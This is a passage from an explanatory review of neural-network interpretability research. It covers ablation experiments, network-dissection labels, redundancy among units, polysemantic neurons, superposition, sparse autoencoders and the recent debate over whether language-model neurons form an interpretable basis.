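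An experiment on an image generator directly tested the units' labels, which the classifier experiment had not done because it selected units by the damage their removal caused. In a network that generates outdoor church scenes, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Forcing 20 "door" units to high values added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky.

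The labels therefore identified units that help to produce trees and doors, though removing all 20 tree units left nearly half the tree pixels, and the kitchen generator could likewise draw windows without its "window" unit. Even so, this was the kind of test the critics wanted. In their position paper, Leavitt and Morcos call single-unit class selectivity a possible "red herring", but they praise the group's earlier work on generators for testing whether changing particular units changes particular objects.

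### Backup units and the choice of zero

If two units carry the same information, removing only one may have no effect, and a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found examples in a small digit-recognition network by removing units in pairs. With both units of one pair removed, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s, although it had classified those same images correctly when either unit was removed alone.

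Redundancy may also explain part of the DeepMind result. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed units cumulatively from fully connected networks. When they ranked units across the whole network, selectivity predicted importance poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the more selective units generally did more damage, at least in networks with ReLUs. The two results are compatible because later layers have both more selective units and more redundancy. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, 100 units were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 to destroy it.

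This cannot be the whole explanation, since Morcos and colleagues also checked layers separately and still found no positive relationship. But they compared selectivity with the effect of removing one unit at a time, when the remaining units can most easily compensate for the loss. Their convolutional networks also used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found a weaker relationship in networks trained that way.

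Recent work on language models has found the same kind of redundancy. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers each contain a block with thousands of units. They found six units, in six different layers, that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average. When they kept only those six units, plus four that are important to a large share of all text, and removed the other 86,006 units in the same blocks, the average change was only 0.08. However, the small groups they found are far from a complete account, since they could explain the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of test prompts.

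*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) reported a more negative result about single units. In a small reasoning model, the typical effect of removing one unit was too small to measure reliably. Rankings of single units from two halves of the data correlated at only 0.059, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100. But Mishra measured the average error over whole passages of reasoning, whereas Shilov and colleagues looked at one kind of prediction. This resembles the difference between overall accuracy and class accuracy in the vision dispute, and a unit with a narrow function would again be hard to detect in the average.

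Setting a unit to zero can also make it look more informative than it is. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 units in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random units to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 units' activations with those from other questions also made almost no difference. The units had nearly the same activations on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model depended on, not information about a particular city.

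Torralba's group also ablated units by setting them to zero. This is a smaller problem for units that are inactive on most images, because zero is their usual value, but it could matter for units that are active most of the time. Morcos and colleagues found that the choice makes a difference in vision networks too, where fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

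### Training networks to be less selective

Even with better controls, ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn a given kind of unit at all. It shows only what happens when a trained network loses a unit it had learned to work with. For example, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* that deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, while deleting non-selective units reduced it. Yet networks with both kinds did better than networks with only one.

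Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. To the usual classification error they added a term for the average class selectivity of the network's units, $\mu_{SI}$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

Training minimises this loss, so a negative $\alpha$ pushes selectivity down and a positive one pushes it up. The selectivity term excludes the output layer, which has to be selective.

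In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, and below 0.10 it got steadily worse. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by roughly 2 points. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and accuracy in the ResNet18 eventually fell to about 25%.

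A network might satisfy the new term by moving its selectivity from single units into combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. The highest selectivity also fell, though it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers.

These experiments are good evidence that networks do not need as much class selectivity as they normally learn. An ordinary network may still use its selective units, even if training could have found another solution. Leavitt and Morcos also did not count units for features such as snow and grass, which a network with low class selectivity could still have.

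In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found that class selectivity helps early in training, which may explain why networks learn it even if they need little of it later. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell back in all but the last of the network's four main blocks. Suppressing it in the first three blocks from the beginning lowered the final accuracy, but suppressing it from the second pass onwards made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective units give the network crude shortcuts while it is still close to a linear function, but they did not establish how these shortcuts help later learning.

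In the trained network, the importance of selective units depended on depth. Removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the first three blocks, much as Morcos and colleagues had found in early layers, but more damage in the last block. Network dissection finds most of its object detectors in the last convolutional layers, so the strongest evidence that selective units are dispensable comes mainly from layers where it finds fewer detectors.

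## Units that respond to several things, and superposition

Even a unit that matters to a network may have no single meaning. The best-known example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is a unit in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual view, as in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, is that cats and cars share nothing that would explain the unit's response to both. Olah and colleagues otherwise found the network surprisingly easy to follow, and could watch it assemble a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

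Network dissection can hide a polysemantic unit because it keeps only the best-scoring label. Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels, half on cats and half on cars, and that the "cat" labels cover 20,000 pixels and the "car" labels 60,000. The IoU is 5,000 / 25,000 = 0.2 for "cat" and 5,000 / 65,000, or about 0.08, for "car". Both pass the threshold of 0.04, but the unit counts only as a cat detector. It would get the same label and score if the half of its mask on cars fell on random background instead.

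A unit that responds to more concepts may get no label. If its 10,000 active pixels were spread evenly over ten concepts with 20,000 labelled pixels each, its IoU with each would be 1,000 / 29,000, or about 0.034, which is too low for a label. The number of unique detectors is therefore a poor measure of how many units are polysemantic.

### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues proposed a reason why networks learn units that respond to several things. They use "feature" to mean any property of the input that a network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. A network may benefit from having more features than a layer has dimensions, and it can store them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

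Suppose a layer has two units and has to store three features: cats, cars and lamps. The network gives each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

$$\text{cat} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{car} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{lamp} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

To read out a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching entry of that feature's direction and adds the results. For a picture of only a cat, the three readouts are (1, −0.5, −0.5). A ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, which leaves the correct values, (1, 0, 0).

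If the picture shows a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The readouts are (0.5, 0.5, −1), and the ReLU leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0). The network detects the right two features, each at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out and the network detects none of them.

Superposition therefore works well for features that seldom occur together. If each of the three independently appears in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, the share is 57%. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When all the features were always present, a network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, a network kept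 all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon.

No rotation can undo this, because there are three features and only two axes. In the example, the cat direction lies exactly on the first axis, but cars and lamps each change the activations of both units. A network could align enough features with its units to do better than random directions in the rotation test and still have many mixed units. Even the best possible rotation, which de Varda and colleagues looked for in language models, would leave some features mixed.

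But a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other possible causes. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the units, as with the lamps and beds whose axes were rotated by 45 degrees. A better rotation would solve that problem completely.

The three-feature example also depends on negative activations. After a ReLU, as in the AlexNet layer that Bau and colleagues rotated, all activations are zero or positive, so no two features can be more than 90 degrees apart. Overlaps between features then always add to a readout of this kind, so a ReLU cannot remove them. Superposition is still possible in such a layer, but the resulting interference is harder to remove.

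### Learned dictionaries

If a layer does store features in superposition, researchers need more directions than it has units. They often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx a_1d_1 + a_2d_2 + \dots + a_md_m.$$

The $d_i$ are the learned directions, and $m$ is usually much larger than the number of units. Training penalises both errors in the sum and the use of many directions at once, so most of the $a_i$ are zero for any one input. In the example above, a dictionary of three directions would be enough, and a picture of a cat would need only one of them.

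The autoencoder is trained to achieve a low error with a small number of active directions, so its success at this does not show that the directions are features of the original network. A large dictionary can succeed partly by fitting accidental patterns in the data. Running the same method on an untrained network would provide a useful comparison, as it would for *Net2Vec*.

Psychophysical experiments (controlled tests of what people perceive) provide some independent evidence that dictionaries are a better basis than single units for interpreting vision networks, the kind of network that started the dispute.

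### A second look at InceptionV1

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread those examples. Cammarata argues that networks mostly put related things in the same unit, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, but calls the essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis.

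On this view, the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay. This resembles the farm-animal unit in *Net2Vec*. The V-shape explanation is testable, since the unit should also respond to similar shapes on other objects. If it is correct, the unit responds to a single feature, but network dissection would still mislabel it as a cat detector or a car detector because Broden has no label for that V shape.

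Cammarata also reinterprets the original example of superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog units in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car feature in an unusual combination of units, from which later units could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right form.

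The main new evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no units that were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but added newer architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, with one unit for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of units caused superposition, the smaller versions should instead have had more units that combined unrelated things.

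This is a good test of the superposition explanation, and unlike most of the recent evidence it concerns an image classifier. But the result depends heavily on what counts as easy to interpret. "Car" is an obvious broader concept, but a researcher who looks hard enough can find something in common between many pairs of things. Newer architectures do not always have more interpretable units. Godfrey and colleagues had found far fewer in a ConvNeXt than in an older ResNet-50, although they scored units against a fixed list of concepts.

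Other researchers were more cautious about the essay. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

### One main job per unit?

In language models like Qwen3-32B, a unit's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two signs often go with different inputs. Cammarata therefore treats each sign as a separate "pole". The essay's most quoted figure comes from his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, where he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

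Earlier estimates were very different. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of a language model's units were interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may account for much of the change, but so may a different idea of what counts as a single job for a unit. Cammarata describes a unit that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this expansion to related patterns recursive generalization and considers it much less worrying than an arbitrary mixture.

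This distinction makes sense as an account of how the unit formed, since someone who watches it during training can see each step. But someone with only the finished network and the label "iy" would not expect the unit to respond to "do it yourself". Cammarata himself warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and closely related meanings. For example, a unit for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

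Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested some of these claims more precisely in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata also co-wrote. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its blocks of units. They grouped each unit's strong activations by the computation the unit was performing. Most units had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the unit's effect, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

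Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each unit and checked whether it predicted the unit's behaviour. Using the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they removed a unit and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could repair at best. Network dissection never put its labels through a test like this, which checks how strongly a unit responds as well as where.

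The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also mattered most to the model's predictions. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen expert blocks to zero, the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. This result alone does not show that each unit has one meaning, because a unit that is usually inactive can still respond to two unrelated things.

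The figure also depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units each of 23 models had to keep active per token (a word or part of a word) to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, which does not use separate experts, the share of units kept active fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number kept active rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have many more units. So even if single units stay easy to interpret, following a single prediction takes more work in a larger model.

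### Units compared with learned features

Units can be as useful as the alternatives even when they respond to several things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared units with sparse autoencoder features for tracing circuits, the sets of connected parts that produce a particular behaviour, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. If units were badly mixed, a circuit should need many more units than features. They found that circuits were as sparse in units as in features, and that about 100 units were enough for one grammar task.

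This weakens a practical argument for autoencoders, because researchers can work with the network's own parts and avoid the errors a second network would introduce. It does not show that each of the 100 units has one meaning, since a polysemantic unit can be part of a small circuit for grammar and do something else in other sentences.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked for that kind of mixture in units' effects on a model's output. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the unit makes the word "John" more likely in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description of the inputs that activate the unit does not mention John.

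In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not rule out units that contribute different concepts at different times, such as one when the activation is positive and another when it is negative. Still, the John example shows that a unit can seem more polysemantic when judged by its inputs than by its effects, and network dissection of a classifier uses only the inputs.

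They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, though those units generally represented concepts related to the fact. The code is distributed, but people can still interpret each unit separately. The 20 units for a ski resort in the vision experiments were similar, and included units that responded to snow, mountains and trees.

Superposition may also be common in one part of a network and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream of a language model but not in the units that read from the stream and write to it. One reason is that the stream needs compression more than the units do. Another is that superposition adds noise. In the three-feature example, two active features came back at half strength, and a network that computed with such errors in every layer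 would have to keep correcting them. This view rests on argument rather than measurement, but it would explain how units could each respond mostly to one thing even if *Toy Models of Superposition* is right about how networks store information.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to the older vision networks. A unit followed by a ReLU has no negative pole, so separating the poles cannot make it cleaner, and the cat-and-car unit responds to both cats and cars with positive activations. But de Varda and colleagues suspect that language requires more sharing of units than vision does. If so, results from language models may understate how clean vision units are.

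### Labels for more than one job

Torralba's group does not seem to have published a direct reply to the superposition argument, but it developed richer labels, which address the more basic problem that one word may not be enough to describe a unit.

Mu and Andreas, the latter also at MIT, had taken a step in this direction in 2020, separately from the group's replies. They scored units against logical combinations of concepts, such as "cat OR car". This method can record that a unit responds to a second concept, but only if the combination scores higher than the first concept alone. In the invented example with 20,000 cat pixels and 60,000 car pixels, "cat OR car" has an IoU of 10,000 / 80,000 = 0.125. That is lower than the 0.2 for "cat" alone, because the unit misses most of the car pixels. If the car labels covered only 20,000 pixels, the combination would score 0.25, more than "cat"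 alone. Neither score would show whether the unit responds to two things or to one shape missing from the list of concepts.

MILAN, which members of the group published with Andreas in 2022, replaces the fixed list with short descriptions, in ordinary language, of the image regions that activate a unit most. Such a description could in principle mention a V shape. MILAN still depends on the strongest responses, which may show only one of the things a unit responds to. MAIA, an AI agent from 2024, can also run experiments by generating or editing images and checking how the unit's activation changes. This kind of test is needed to choose between "cats and cars" and "V shapes".

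Sarah Schwettmann worked on both MILAN and MAIA, and co-wrote the paper on language-model circuits with Arora and colleagues. That paper is the closest anyone from this line of work has come to answering the superposition argument. She and her coauthors accept that concepts need not line up with single units, but defend units as a practical basis for tracing what a network does.
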